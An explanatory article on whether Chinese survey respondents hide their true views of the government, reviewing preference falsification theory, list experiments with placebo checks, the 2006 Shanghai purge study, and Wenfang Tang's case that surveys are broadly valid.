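# Do Chinese survey respondents say what they think? The debate on self-censorship and preference falsification

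## Why might respondents hide their views, and how can a survey detect it?

Surveys in mainland China have recorded very high support for the central government for more than two decades. The longest independent series comes from the Ash Center at Harvard University, which commissioned eight waves of face-to-face interviews with more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016. *Understanding CCP Resilience* (Cunningham, Saich and Turiel, 2020) reports that the share of respondents satisfied with the central government rose from 86.1 per cent in the first wave to 93.1 per cent in the last. (The CCP is the ruling Chinese Communist Party.) In October and November 2025, the public relations firm Edelman surveyed 1,200 people in China online for its annual trust survey, and 86 per cent trusted the government to do what is right (Edelman, 2026). The average across the 28 countries in the survey was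 53 per cent, and the American figure was 39 per cent.

Political scientists disagree about how much of the support for the regime in Chinese surveys is sincere. Two survey experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* point to hidden opposition and fear of repression, while Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang (2018), in *Who is afraid of the Chinese state?*, present evidence against fear as the explanation. The dispute is about what respondents would say if their answers had no consequences, which nobody can observe directly.

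The economist Timur Kuran introduced the terms for this problem in papers from the late 1980s. One of these papers, *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), uses them to explain why almost nobody foresaw certain revolutions. It distinguishes a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from their public preference, which they express to other people. Preference falsification means stating a public preference that differs from the private one because of perceived pressure. Self-censorship is a wider term because it also covers keeping quiet.

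Kuran's model places each person's private preference, x, on a line from 0 (the government's programme) to 1 (the opposition's). S is the share of the public that the person expects to side with the opposition. The person then compares two payoffs:

Backing the government = f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

Backing the opposition = F(S) + N(x)

The f and F terms stand for reputation, meaning what a person gains from being known for a stance, and they grow with the size of the camp. N stands for integrity, the comfort of saying something close to what one thinks. The sum does not include the political outcome, because one person among millions cannot change it.

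If N(x) = x, a person at x = 0.8 gains 0.8 in integrity from speaking for the opposition and 0.2 from speaking for the government. This person will still praise the government as long as the reputational advantage of doing so exceeds 0.6. If the opposition starts to look larger, that advantage shrinks, and once it falls below 0.6, the person will support the opposition in public without having changed their private views.

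On this account, a widely disliked government can look secure until shortly before it falls. In September 1977, sixteen months before the end of the Iranian monarchy, a CIA study judged the Shah's position to be very secure. But sincere and falsified support sound alike, so an observer can't use the theory to tell which one a particular country has. People may also falsify their views without fearing the police, since Kuran includes camaraderie and social approval among the reputational motives. Kuran is writing about public declarations, whereas survey interviews are supposed to be confidential, so how far the theory applies to surveys depends on whether respondents believe their answers will be kept confidential.

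### Four conditions for a false answer

In *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020) define sensitivity bias as the difference, caused by a question's sensitivity, between the share of people who give an answer when asked directly and the share for whom it is true. They argue that this bias arises only if respondents have someone in mind while answering, think that person could learn their answer, think that person prefers a particular answer, and expect a bad consequence if they don't give it. If any of these four conditions is missing, a direct question should be free of this bias.

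When an interviewer comes to the door and asks a shopkeeper in a Chinese county town about the central government, the shopkeeper might answer with the interviewer, a neighbour within earshot or the state in mind. Respondents may think of the state even if the survey has no official sponsor. At the end of interviews for the Afrobarometer, a survey of African countries, respondents are asked who they think sent the interviewer. Blair and colleagues show in their supplementary materials that the answers vary a great deal between people and between countries, and that some respondents name the government.

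Respondents may hide their views if they think the state could learn their answers. An interviewer hears the answers and knows the respondent's address. Members of an online panel, who have signed up to take internet surveys, don't face an interviewer, but they do have accounts with the panel company. Promises of confidentiality help only if respondents believe them.

The preferred answer to questions about the central government is well known. Propaganda supplies it, schools test pupils on Party ideology, and some people may treat a survey as another test with right and wrong answers. The preferred answer is much less clear for lower levels of government. In the Ash Center's 2003 wave, 51.6 per cent of respondents told interviewers that they were dissatisfied with their township government. In 2016 a quarter still said so, against 4.3 per cent for the central government. So Chinese respondents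 do criticise officials in face-to-face interviews. Either the central government really is more popular or criticising it feels more dangerous, and these figures are consistent with both explanations.

The last factor is the harm respondents expect from giving the wrong answer. Blair and colleagues mention harassment and imprisonment, though embarrassment would also count. Edelman's technical notes offer indirect evidence of such a risk in China. On the advice of its sample partner's legal team, the firm drops some questions in some countries so that neither it nor its respondents break local laws. In China it did not ask whether the government is honest or corrupt, or whether it serves everyone or only certain groups. Respondents may well see the same legal risk in those questions. However, Edelman still asked them directly whether they trust the government.

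Blair and colleagues judge that authoritarian countries such as China plausibly meet all four conditions. This suggests that respondents there overstate their support, but not by how much. The conditions also apply only if each respondent has a definite opinion to hide, which is a strong assumption about people who seldom discuss politics.

### How a list experiment works

Researchers usually estimate how many respondents hide their views with a list experiment, which reveals the views of a group without revealing those of any member. Suppose a polling firm randomly splits 2,000 people into two halves. Interviewers read the first half, the control group, four harmless statements: "I own a bicycle," "I cooked dinner yesterday," "I have visited Shanghai," and "I follow a football team." They ask each respondent to say how many of the statements are true for them, but not which ones. The other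 half, the treatment group, hears the same four statements and a fifth, "I support the central government."

If the control group averages 1.6 and the treatment group 2.3, the extra 0.7 comes from the fifth statement, because randomly assigned groups should average about the same on the four harmless ones. This means that 70 per cent of people counted the fifth statement. The interviewer cannot tell who they were, because someone who answers "two" may or may not support the government. If 94 per cent of the sample say yes to a direct question, the direct-list gap is 24 percentage points.

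Interpreting that gap as sensitivity bias requires assuming that people count the sensitive statement truthfully ("no liars") and that its presence does not change how they count the other four ("no design effects").

Even when both assumptions hold, the method is costly in precision. With two equal groups, the variance of the list estimate is

(π(1 − π) + 4V + 4C) / (N − 1)

where π is the true share, N the number of respondents, V the variance of the control group's counts and C the covariance between those counts and the sensitive view. For a direct question the variance is only p(1 − p) / (N − 1), where p is the share who say yes. Blair and colleagues work through a case with 2,000 respondents, a true share of 50 per cent and a bias of 10 points, taking V = 0.75 and C = 0.025 from the average of existing list experiments. The top line of the list formula then comes to 3.35, and 3.0 of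 that is noise from the harmless statements. The standard error, the square root of the variance, is about 4.1 points for the list and 1.1 for the direct question. That is about 14 times the variance, and a list experiment would need 28,000 people to match a direct question put to 2,000.

With the same V and C, the gap in the invented example has a standard error of about 4.1 points, nearly all of it from the list. The 95 per cent confidence interval therefore runs from about 16 to 32 points.

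A slightly biased direct question can thus be more accurate than an unbiased list. Blair and colleagues compare the two by root mean square error, which combines squared bias with variance. According to the corrected figures in the *Errata* to their article, on Coppock's website, the list is the better estimator only if the direct question's bias exceeds about 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents, or 3.9 points with 2,000. (Both thresholds are close to the list's standard error at that sample size.) The bias must be larger still to be detected reliably. With 1,000 respondents, it must exceed 16 points for a study to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Of the 264 list experiments that Blair and colleagues collected, 98 had so few respondents that a direct question would probably have been more accurate.

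A list can be useful for measuring support for authoritarian governments, since the average gap there is about 14 points. Comparing groups is harder. With a standard list and 2,000 respondents, a researcher would need a real difference of more than 20 points to show that true support differs between groups such as city dwellers and villagers. One cheap improvement, which roughly halves the variance, is to give every respondent two lists with different harmless statements and add the sensitive statement to just one of them.

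### Exposed answers, careless counts and long lists

The protection disappears at the two ends of the scale. In the example, a treatment-group member for whom none of the five statements is true has to answer "zero", which reveals that they do not support the government. An answer of "five" reveals a supporter, which is not dangerous in China, so for lists about regime support the problem is at the bottom of the scale. A dissenter who should answer "zero" may say "one" to be safe. This raises the list estimate of support and makes preference falsification look smaller than it is. Researchers try to keep people away from the ends by mixing common and rare statements, and by choosing ones that are rarely true of the same person.

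When support is high, carelessness usually has the opposite effect and lowers the list estimate. *List Experiments With Measurement Error* (Blair, Chou and Imai 2019) studies errors of this kind, which come from inattention or poor fieldwork, not a wish to deceive. The simplest case is a respondent who picks any available number at random. Such people average 2 on a four-statement list and 2.5 on a five-statement list, so they contribute a difference of 0.5 whatever they think of the government. Suppose true support is 94 per cent, nobody lies and one respondent in five is careless. The list estimate will be 0.8 × 94 + 0.2 × 50, or about 85 per cent, which would wrongly suggest nine points of hidden opposition. But more than half the sample would have to answer at random to lower the estimate from 94 to 70 per cent, so carelessness is a poor explanation for very large gaps.

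Artificial deflation is harder to rule out. It is a tendency to undercount the items on a list, and to undercount more as the list gets longer. If true support in the example were 94 per cent, the treatment group should average 2.54. But if people miss, on average, about a quarter of a statement more on a list of five than on a list of four, the average drops to 2.3 and the firm reports a gap of 24 points. The firm cannot tell from the two averages whether undercounting or fear produced that gap.

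Researchers can check a list experiment by running a second one, called a placebo list, on a statement that nobody has reason to hide. The direct question and the placebo list should give the same estimate, and a gap between them suggests that the method itself is at fault.

### Putin, Castro and the placebo lists

The best demonstration is a pair of list experiments on support for Vladimir Putin, which the political scientist Timothy Frye and three co-authors ran in Russia in January and March 2015. Each had about 1,600 respondents in a nationally representative survey by the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation. One control list named three politicians of the day, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov. In January, people shown this list supported 1.11 of the politicians on average, while those shown the same list plus Putin supported 1.92. The difference puts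 support for Putin at 81 per cent, compared with 86 per cent when people were asked directly. A list of past leaders (Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin) gave 79 per cent. In *Is Putin's popularity real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017) concluded that the approval ratings largely reflected what Russians thought. They also found little sign that floor effects had inflated the estimates, which was a concern because people liked so few of the other politicians.

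They had also included a placebo list, which asked about Fidel Castro alongside Alexander Lukashenko, Angela Merkel and Nelson Mandela, on the premise that Russians have no reason to hide their opinion of a former Cuban leader. Castro's support was 60 per cent when people were asked directly and nine points lower on the list, a gap about the same size as Putin's. Taken alone, this was weak evidence, since the confidence interval in the team's later memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars of the region, runs from 19 points below the direct answer to 2 points above it.

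The team surveyed Russians again between November 2020 and June 2022. By the end of that period, Russian security services had poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, and the authorities had arrested him on his return and detained many protesters. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) found much larger gaps than before, including for the placebo figures. The placebos now included Brezhnev and Pavel Grudinin, a businessman who had stood for president as the Communist candidate.

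| Survey | Person | Direct question (%) | List (%) | Direct-list gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Putin | 88 | 79–80 | 8–9 |
| March 2015 | Castro (placebo) | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63 | 40–44 | 19–23 |
| March 2021 | Castro (placebo) | 56 | 34 | 22 |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69 | 46–48 | 21–23 |
| June 2021 | Brezhnev (placebo) | 61 | 39 | 22 |
| June 2021 | Grudinin (placebo) | 30 | 18 | 12 |
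| June 2022 | Putin | 84 | 63 | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro (placebo) | 54 | 40 | 14 |

Artificial deflation explains the whole pattern with one assumption, that the placebo names really were harmless. Without the placebo rows, the results would suggest that Putin was 10 to 20 points less popular than in the polls and that fear had grown since 2015. But for that to be true, Russians must also have been hiding their opinions of Castro and Brezhnev, to about the same extent. The fear explanation must also account for Navalny's results. If any name was dangerous in early 2021, it was his, so a list should have uncovered secret supporters. Yet his support was 20 to 22 per cent by direct question and 15 to 23 per cent on the lists. Artificial deflation also implies that Navalny had more support than either method showed.

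Frye and colleagues lean towards this second reading and think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated, but they do not claim to have settled the question. Deflation might differ from one name to the next, in which case these lists cannot give anyone's true level of support. Subtracting the placebo gap from Putin's gap in June 2022 leaves 7 points of possible falsification, plus or minus roughly 12. Random answering does not explain the results, because it would have pushed Grudinin's 30 per cent up towards 50, and his list estimate fell to 18.

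The researchers also don't know why the deflation grew. Levada had switched from paper to tablets and had taken over the random assignment from them, but neither change obviously explains it. Using politicians as the harmless items doesn't explain it either, because the gaps widened to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro when the team replaced the names with everyday statements in June 2022. The researchers write that without the placebos, they might have made "very strong – and potentially very wrong – claims" about falsification.

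The lists were still somewhat useful for measuring change. From June 2021, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, to June 2022, Putin's support rose by 15 points both on the direct question and on the list of past leaders. If deflation stayed constant over that year, the rise was real, though the level of support remains in doubt.

In a Chinese survey, a gap of about 20 points between direct and list estimates is weak evidence of fear unless the same survey included a placebo list, because Frye and colleagues found a gap at least as large for Castro in March 2021. The 14-point average for authoritarian governments has the same weakness, since it includes four of the 2015 Putin lists and averages raw gaps without correcting for deflation. Lists can also overstate support, as one did for Putin in a similar Russian experiment with online samples that Frye and colleagues cite. An error of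 that kind in a Chinese online panel would make hidden opposition look smaller than it is.

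## How much does stated support change under pressure or under anonymity?

Artificial deflation affects only list experiments, so researchers can avoid it by comparing answers to direct questions before and after a sudden rise in political pressure. Interviewers for Renmin University's Chinese General Social Survey happened to be working in Shanghai when such a rise occurred. On the evening of 25 September 2006, national television announced that the Party had dismissed Chen Liangyu, the city's Party secretary and a Politburo member, and was investigating him for corruption. The interviewers spoke to 119 people before the news and 281 after it.

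Jiang and Yang, in *Lying or Believing?* (2016), treated this as a natural experiment, in which outside events rather than researchers sort people into groups. As mayor, Chen had received the highest approval rating in a 2002 survey of ten cities. Chinese media presented his fall as a blow against corruption, while most foreign media described a power struggle in which the national leader, Hu Jintao, removed an ally of his predecessor. Shanghai residents who believed the foreign account had new reasons to resent the central leadership and to hide that resentment.

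### Explicit and implicit questions

Jiang and Yang chose three explicit questions, each with an obviously loyal answer. Respondents said whether they agreed that following the government can never be wrong, that China needs no more democracy as long as the economy keeps growing, and that government decisions should override those of the courts. The three implicit questions, which had no obviously safe answer, covered how happy respondents were, whether courts always agree with the government on major cases, and which group had gained most in the previous ten years.

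People who believed the corruption charges should have become happier, thought better of the courts and been readier to name government officials as the group that had gained most. Sceptics should have become unhappier and more cynical about the courts, with no reason to change their minds about officials. Jiang and Yang combined the explicit answers into an index of "expressed support" and the implicit ones into an index of "actual support". They then estimated the effect of the purge on each index by a method called difference-in-differences:

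Effect = (Shanghai after − Shanghai before) − (other provinces after − other provinces before)

Subtracting the change in other provinces removes the effect of anything that shifted opinion nationwide that autumn. The method assumes that, without the announcement, opinion in Shanghai would have changed as it did in the other provinces, and the two did move together until then.

Expressed support rose by up to 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary), while actual support fell by 0.5 to 0.6. *Retrieving True Preference under Authoritarianism* (Baik and Shen, 2025) reanalyses the Shanghai answers and reports that the share agreeing that following the government is always correct rose from 67 per cent before the announcement to 83 per cent afterwards.

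They also sorted respondents by their pattern of answers to eight questions. Consistent supporters made up 63 per cent of the sample before the purge and 65 per cent after it, while consistent critics fell from 37 to 6 per cent. A new group, 29 per cent of the sample, tended to back the government on the bluntest question or skip it, but gave critical answers to some of the others. This suggests that the purge made critics more guarded but had little effect on supporters. However, Baik and Shen warn that inconsistent answers can also come from inattention or mixed opinions.

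### Do happiness and courts measure support for the regime?

Happiness is a poor measure of support for a regime, because a purge could sadden or frighten people who still think well of the central government. The question about courts is ambiguous too, because even someone who welcomed Chen's dismissal had just watched the Party act on a major case before any court had heard it. Answers to the question about who had gained most barely changed. Jiang and Yang counted "government officials" as the supportive answer to that question because it implied belief in the charges against Chen, but at any other time it would have sounded like a complaint. So the index measures whether people accepted the official story about Chen, which is narrower than support for the regime.

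Jiang and Yang tested their questions in a 2013 online survey of 311 people. One group gave the answers they thought most people would give, and another gave their own. The two groups' answers differed on all the explicit questions but none of the implicit ones, which suggests only the explicit ones were sensitive. In another online experiment, Jiang and Yang described a senior official's dismissal as either an anti-corruption case or a power struggle, and the answers changed largely as they had predicted.

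Jiang and Yang also tested whether stated support varied with the interviewer's age, a comparison that does not depend on the implicit questions. The interviewers were mostly students and laid-off workers, and Jiang and Yang reasoned that respondents were more likely to mistake an older one for an agent of the state. After the purge, people in Shanghai expressed more support to older interviewers. Jiang and Yang found no clear relationship before the purge, although 119 interviews may be too few to reveal one. An interviewer's age should not change what people sincerely believe, so this is good evidence that some respondents were adjusting their answers.

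Jiang and Yang tested whether the rise in expressed support could have been sincere because the new leadership's show of strength had impressed people. They found no sign of this. Respondents did not become more optimistic about their family's finances or more supportive of the state running industries.

The study measures a change after a shock, so we cannot infer from it how much people falsify their views in an ordinary month. Some of the 67 per cent who agreed before the announcement may already have been hiding their opinions. The effect may also have been brief. Jiang and Yang left the November interviews out of some of their models because they expected Chen's fall to be less on people's minds by then.

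### Online list experiments

List experiments can estimate how much people conceal in ordinary times, if the method works. At least four teams have tried them on Chinese internet users. Li, Shi and Zhu, in *The Faces of China's Online Labor Markets*, recruited 1,419 people in July and August 2016 through Zhubajie, a website where freelancers find design and service jobs. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, turned four common measures of regime support into lists for a web survey. In the version they published in 2019, the gap between direct answers and the list estimate for confidence in the central government was 25 points, according to Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*.

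Nicholson and Huang ran their own survey of 1,602 people between April and June 2018. They asked how far respondents trusted the central government, and their city or county government, "to do what is right". In the list version, respondents counted how many groups they trusted out of neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. The treatment groups' lists also included one of the two governments. A separate list covered the March 2018 decision to remove the presidential term limit from the constitution.

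The two survey experiments that point to hidden opposition and fear of repression took place in June and November 2020. Each had about 2,000 online respondents, with quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. One list included "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership" with statements about eating out every day, frugality and being close to nature.

The table shows results from three of the teams. For distrust, bribery and fear, a negative gap is the sign of concealment.

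| Survey | Statement | Direct question (%) | List (%) | Direct-list gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Shi and Zhu, 2016 | Distrusts central leaders | 10 | 38 | −28 |
| Li, Shi and Zhu, 2016 | Has bribed an official | 32 | 47 | −15 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts the central government | 90.4 | 76.7 | 13.7 |
| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Trusts local government | 72.3 | 67.0 | 5.3 |
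| Nicholson and Huang, 2018 | Supports removing the term limit | 59.6 | 37.0 | 22.6 |
| June and November 2020 | Supports Xi Jinping | about 95 | 65–70 | 25–30 |
| June and November 2020 | Government works for the people | 90–94 | about 65 | 25–29 |
| June and November 2020 | China's system of government is best | 85–89 | just over 50 | about 35 |
| June and November 2020 | Would not protest, out of fear | 8 | about 40 | about −32 |

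Even in the list experiments, most respondents support the government on every question except the term limit. The direct figure for the term limit excludes people who chose "neither support nor oppose", so about 40 per cent of those who took a side opposed the change openly. On the list, only 44 per cent of the neutral group supported it. Nicholson and Huang can't conclude that most people opposed the change, because the confidence interval around the list estimate of 37 per cent support includes 50 per cent.

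Their 5.3-point gap for local government could easily be chance. The confidence interval for that list estimate, 67 per cent, also includes 50 per cent, so it extends at least 17 points either side. The data therefore give only weak support to their conclusion that people fear the central government more than local government.

None of these surveys used a probability sample, and Zhubajie's users trusted the government less than respondents in national surveys did. But Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, found a gap in face-to-face data too. They used a list experiment with 12,156 of the respondents to a nationally representative survey in 2015, and estimated that 23.4 per cent trusted county or district officials. In another national survey a year earlier, which used a direct question, the figure was 37.8 per cent. The size of this gap depends partly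 on the researchers' decision to count 6 or above as trust on the direct question's scale from 0 to 10.

### Are the list figures an upper limit on support?

The researchers who ran the 2020 experiments call their list figures an upper bound on support, because people who worry about online surveillance may hide their views even on a list. That would be correct if fear were the only source of error, but artificial deflation could make the list figures lower than true support. Neither the article nor its appendix reports a placebo list that could rule this out. The gap for Xi is not much larger than the one for Castro in Russia in March 2021.

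The appendix also suggests that many respondents counted badly. The team asked them directly about hiking, travel and city life, and later included the same topics in a list. By this check, about half were not answering carefully. However, the results were much the same when the team dropped these respondents, which counts against carelessness as the main explanation.

Undercounting cannot explain why the list put fear at 40 per cent when the direct question put it at 8 per cent, because undercounting would have lowered the list figure. However, the two figures don't measure the same thing. Only people who had said they would not protest (64 per cent of the sample in June) were asked the direct question, and they had to choose between fear and support for government policies as their reason. Everyone was given the list, which did not force that choice, so a respondent could agree that fear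 would keep them at home and also like the policies. In June, 22 per cent of respondents also said outright that they were willing to protest against the government, which is surprising if most critics were too frightened to answer honestly.

The article gives its average gap as 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another, and the appendix does not show which is correct. The rounded figures for the three questions about support imply an average gap of about 30 points, which is closer to 28.5.

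The 2016 bribery result is better evidence that list experiments can uncover what Chinese respondents hide. Undercounting would have lowered the list figure, and about five in six respondents would have had to answer at random to raise it from 32 to 47 per cent. But people's willingness to admit a crime in a list experiment is weak evidence of how many hide their opinion of the government.

### How China compares with other authoritarian countries

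The Chinese gaps are mostly large by international standards, but not extraordinary. According to the *Errata*, the average gap that Blair and colleagues found across 21 studies of authoritarian regimes is 14.2 points, with a 50 per cent predictive interval of 4.5 to 23.9 points. Half of the true gaps in comparable studies should fall in this range and about a quarter above it. Nicholson and Huang's gap of 13.7 points for the central government is therefore almost exactly average, while gaps of 25 points or more are in the top quarter. The largest single estimate in the pool was 43 points.

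Blair and colleagues stopped collecting data at the end of 2017, so their average does not include the Chinese experiments of 2018 and 2020. The average may also be too high, because many researchers told the team that they had "not found anything" with a list experiment and had not tried to publish it. Blair and colleagues searched hard for unpublished work but are sure they missed some. They say the direction of any resulting bias is hard to guess, because some researchers hope to find no gap.

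### Who conceals most?

Several studies suggest that better-off people conceal their views the most. In Shanghai, the difference between expressed and actual support grew most among the richest fifth, college-educated people, daily internet users and public-sector employees. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents. Nicholson and Huang found that high-income respondents, but not low-income ones, overstated their trust in both levels of government.

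Jiang and Yang explain that such people are more likely to have heard another version of events and have more to lose. Private-sector employees in Shanghai fit this account. Their actual support also fell after the purge, but their expressed support did not rise, perhaps because their careers depend less on the state.

Fear may not be the only reason respondents overstate their support. Nicholson and Huang measured self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to impress others. High self-monitors overstated their trust in the central government more than low self-monitors did, which suggests that people praise it partly to make a good impression. Self-monitoring made no difference for local government or the term limit.

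The 2020 experiments found no consistent differences by income or between urban and rural areas, but support for Xi on the lists was about 20 points lower among ethnic minorities than among the Han majority. According to the article, minorities also claimed more support than Han respondents when asked directly, which suggests that they falsify more. The appendix shows that this was true only in June, and that in November minorities claimed less support than Han respondents. The list difference is still large enough to suggest more concealment among minorities, but it comes from only about 200 minority respondents in each survey, split between two lists.

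Li, Lü and colleagues found gaps of similar size in every group except the poorest fifth. They also compared earlier studies and found no consistent pattern by age. Samples this small make such disagreements likely. The richest fifth of the Shanghai sample was at most about 80 people, and only about two dozen of them were interviewed before the purge. The most consistent finding is that richer people tend to conceal more, but no single study establishes it.

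### False explanations for trust

If everyone exaggerated their trust by the same amount, researchers could still compare groups and work out what makes people trust the government. It is a bigger problem if some groups exaggerate more than others. Suppose that 25 per cent of villagers with a state pension trust county officials, as do 25 per cent of those without one, but pensioners are more afraid of seeming ungrateful. If 40 per cent of pensioners and 30 per cent of the others claim to trust officials, the pension will seem to raise trust by ten percentage points when it has no effect.

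In the national data analysed by Li, Lü and colleagues, people with health insurance, pension insurance or a place in the rural pension scheme were more likely to say they trusted local officials when asked directly. In the list experiment, these relationships were close to zero or negative, and none was statistically significant. The team also reanalysed Nicholson and Huang's data on trust in the central government and found that Confucian values were associated with higher trust in the direct answers but not in the list experiment.

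List estimates are too noisy to rule out a modest real effect. But Li, Lü and colleagues also compared the same people's direct answers over time, which cancels out any constant exaggeration by each person. The apparent effect of the rural pension scheme again shrank to about zero. This comparison also removes other lasting differences between people who join the scheme and people who don't, so it cannot show on its own that misreporting produced the original result. Together, the two methods still cast doubt on the common argument that welfare programmes have made Chinese citizens trust their government more, at least when it comes to local officials.

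## Why do Wenfang Tang and others consider the surveys broadly valid?

The political scientist Wenfang Tang has made the fullest case that Chinese respondents mostly mean what they say. Tang's *Populist Authoritarianism* (2016) uses surveys from 1987 to 2015 to argue that the Party has real support, partly because it responds quickly to complaints. This argument depends on respondents answering honestly, so one chapter tests their honesty with list experiments and laboratory measures of implicit attitudes.

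Tang restated the case in *The “Surprise” of Authoritarian Resilience in China*, a 2018 article for *American Affairs*, noting that many different organisations have found high support for the regime, however they worded the question. This is weak evidence, since frightened people would give loyal answers to all of them. His findings on conflict are more useful. In a 2004 survey, only 6 per cent of people involved in a legal dispute chose to do nothing, while the rest turned to courts, mediators, journalists, petitions or protests. People who said they trusted the central government were also more likely to protest, which would be odd if it were mainly timid people who said so. However, Tang mentions a rival explanation from Kevin O'Brien and Lianjiang Li, who argue that protesters use the central government's own promises against local officials. Protesters who do this have a reason to say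 they trust Beijing even if they don't.

The events of 1989 provide a rare check on survey answers. A government think tank had surveyed city dwellers twice a year since 1987, and its researchers saw dissatisfaction with inflation, unemployment and official inefficiency rise rapidly. Early in 1989 the head of the survey team, Yang Guansan, warned the Party leader Zhao Ziyang of possible unrest, and mass protests began that April. So respondents had been willing to complain to a state pollster, and their complaints reflected real discontent. The authorities then jailed Yang for instigating the protests, but they did not punish the respondents. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, writes that he has never heard of anyone getting into trouble over a survey answer. Respondents may not know that, though, and complaining about prices is safer than saying one distrusts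 the Party.

Tang calls the fear explanation "a little out of date". He cites research published in 2013 by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who found that Chinese internet users criticised the government freely as long as they did not call for collective action. Since then, the authorities have detained government critics and rights lawyers, so their findings may be a poor guide to what people feel able to say now.

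### Tang's list experiment

Tang's most direct evidence is a list experiment in the Chinese part of the 2012–13 World Values Survey, for which interviewers questioned a nationally representative sample face to face. According to Nicholson and Huang, 92 per cent of respondents said directly that they trusted the central government, while the list experiment's estimate was 88 per cent. This 4-point gap is far smaller than the gaps of 25 points or more in some online experiments.

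Tang's own summary in American Affairs gives a different figure, saying that 8 to 10 per cent of respondents hid their unhappiness with the central government. The discrepancy may be because his book includes more than one list experiment. He argues that even after allowing for this hidden unhappiness, support in China is among the highest in the world.

If about 2,000 people took part and their counts varied as much as in a typical list experiment, the 4-point gap has a standard error of about 4 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −4 to 12 points. Tang's result is therefore consistent with either complete honesty or moderate concealment, but not with a gap of 25 points. If the list worked as intended, people in China were not concealing their views on that scale in 2012–13.

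The researchers who ran the 2020 online experiments doubt that Tang's list experiment worked. They argue that some of the harmless statements were too easy to check. An interviewer or neighbour might know whether someone goes to a sports match every week, and could subtract that from the total to guess the sensitive answer. They would instead have asked whether people consider themselves sports fans. They also report that people in face-to-face surveys sometimes count the items on their fingers, where the interviewer can see. And they say that too many of Tang's respondents gave the lowest or highest possible count, which reveals the sensitive answer.

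All three faults would encourage critics to hide their views on the list as well, which would make the gap too small. There is some evidence against the last one. Nicholson and Huang used several of Tang's items in their own list of people and groups to trust, and no more than 5.5 per cent of their control group gave the lowest or highest possible count. But they surveyed people online and did not use all of Tang's items. Undercounting of long lists would have widened Tang's gap, so a small gap could also result from two errors that partly cancel out.

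Nicholson and Huang found a larger gap in 2018 than Tang had. They suggest that real trust may have fallen since Tang's survey and that the question may have become more sensitive, but they accept that the switch from face-to-face to online interviews could explain part of the difference. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference could also be due to chance.

They also point out that the reported level of trust depends on how researchers summarise the answers. The figure of 92 per cent comes from counting each answer as either trust or distrust. When Tang averaged the different levels of trust in the 2001 and 2007 surveys, he got a figure in the mid-70s. Some of the apparent near-unanimity therefore comes from counting lukewarm supporters as full ones, not from dishonest answers.

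### Naming the Party

If fear inflates reported support, respondents should report more support when they believe the Party will learn their answers. Lei and Lu tested this in 2017 by randomly assigning people to an ordinary face-to-face interview or to one in which the interviewer said the Party had sponsored the survey. People who were told the Party was the sponsor were not significantly more likely to skip questions, and they did not express significantly more trust in the political system. *In search of self-censorship* (Shen and Truex, 2020) cites the experiment as a sign that political wariness may have only a limited influence on Chinese survey answers.

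The result counts against the view that respondents constantly calculate risks, but it has another, less reassuring possible explanation. Respondents in the ordinary interview may already have assumed that the state was behind it. If so, naming the Party gave the other group no new information, and both groups could have been equally guarded. Asking people afterwards who they thought had sent the interviewer, as the Afrobarometer does, would help distinguish the two explanations.

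Stated trust also has little room to rise when it is already around 90 per cent. With 500 people in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of almost four points, so an experiment of that size could easily miss a small effect. Jiang and Yang did find that people in Shanghai changed their answers after the 2006 purge, but a purge is a much stronger warning than an interviewer's remark about sponsorship.

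Stockmann and colleagues studied people's feelings about the state without asking about trust. They relied on affect transfer, the tendency for feelings about one thing to influence how people judge something else they see with it. Adults in China rated television advertisements, and some also saw the name of a central political institution. If the name had frightened people, they should have liked the advertisement less. Instead, they transferred positive feelings about the state to the advertisement.

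The critics who ran the 2020 experiments object that studies of this kind offer less anonymity than a list experiment. They are right, but a participant who wanted to look loyal would first have to realise that rating an advertisement might count as commenting on the state. A bigger weakness is that the experiment measures an average. If 80 per cent of participants felt warmly towards the institution and 20 per cent feared it, the average effect could still be positive. The study is therefore good evidence that fear of the state is not the typical reaction, but it can't show whether a minority large enough to matter is misreporting its views, or whether people exaggerate for other reasons, such as politeness.

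### Reactions too quick to censor

Psychologists developed implicit association tests to measure attitudes that people are unwilling or unable to report. The tests measure how quickly people link two ideas, on the theory that they have no time to edit their reactions. Tang used implicit measures in the laboratory, and he and his co-authors saw the results as evidence that political pressure has little effect on survey answers.

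Nicholson and Huang describe implicit trust as automatic, gut-level trust in government. They and a third researcher tested it online in 2018. Respondents saw the word "government" along with words such as "reliable", "honest", "unreliable" and "dishonest", and sorted them as fast as they could by pressing one of two keys. "Government" shared a key with the trust words in one round and with the distrust words in the other. Each person's score was the difference between their average response times in the two rounds, divided by the standard deviation of their response times. Scores could range from −2 to 2, and a positive score meant the person was faster when "government" shared a key with the trust words.

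Of the 1,543 people with usable results, 83.7 per cent had positive scores, and the average was 0.29. About 71 per cent scored above the midpoint on a set of ordinary questions about trust in government. If many respondents loathed the government and lied about it, one would expect their ordinary answers to show more trust than their quick reactions.

However, the two measures had almost no correlation (−0.0015). People who openly said they distrusted the government were about as likely to have a positive score as people who said they trusted it. The test therefore cannot identify who is lying, and it may not measure political approval. Americans also tend to show implicit trust in their government, though many say they distrust it. The researchers think implicit trust comes largely from schooling and early socialisation. In their Chinese sample, the most educated people had more implicit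 trust than the least educated but reported less trust.

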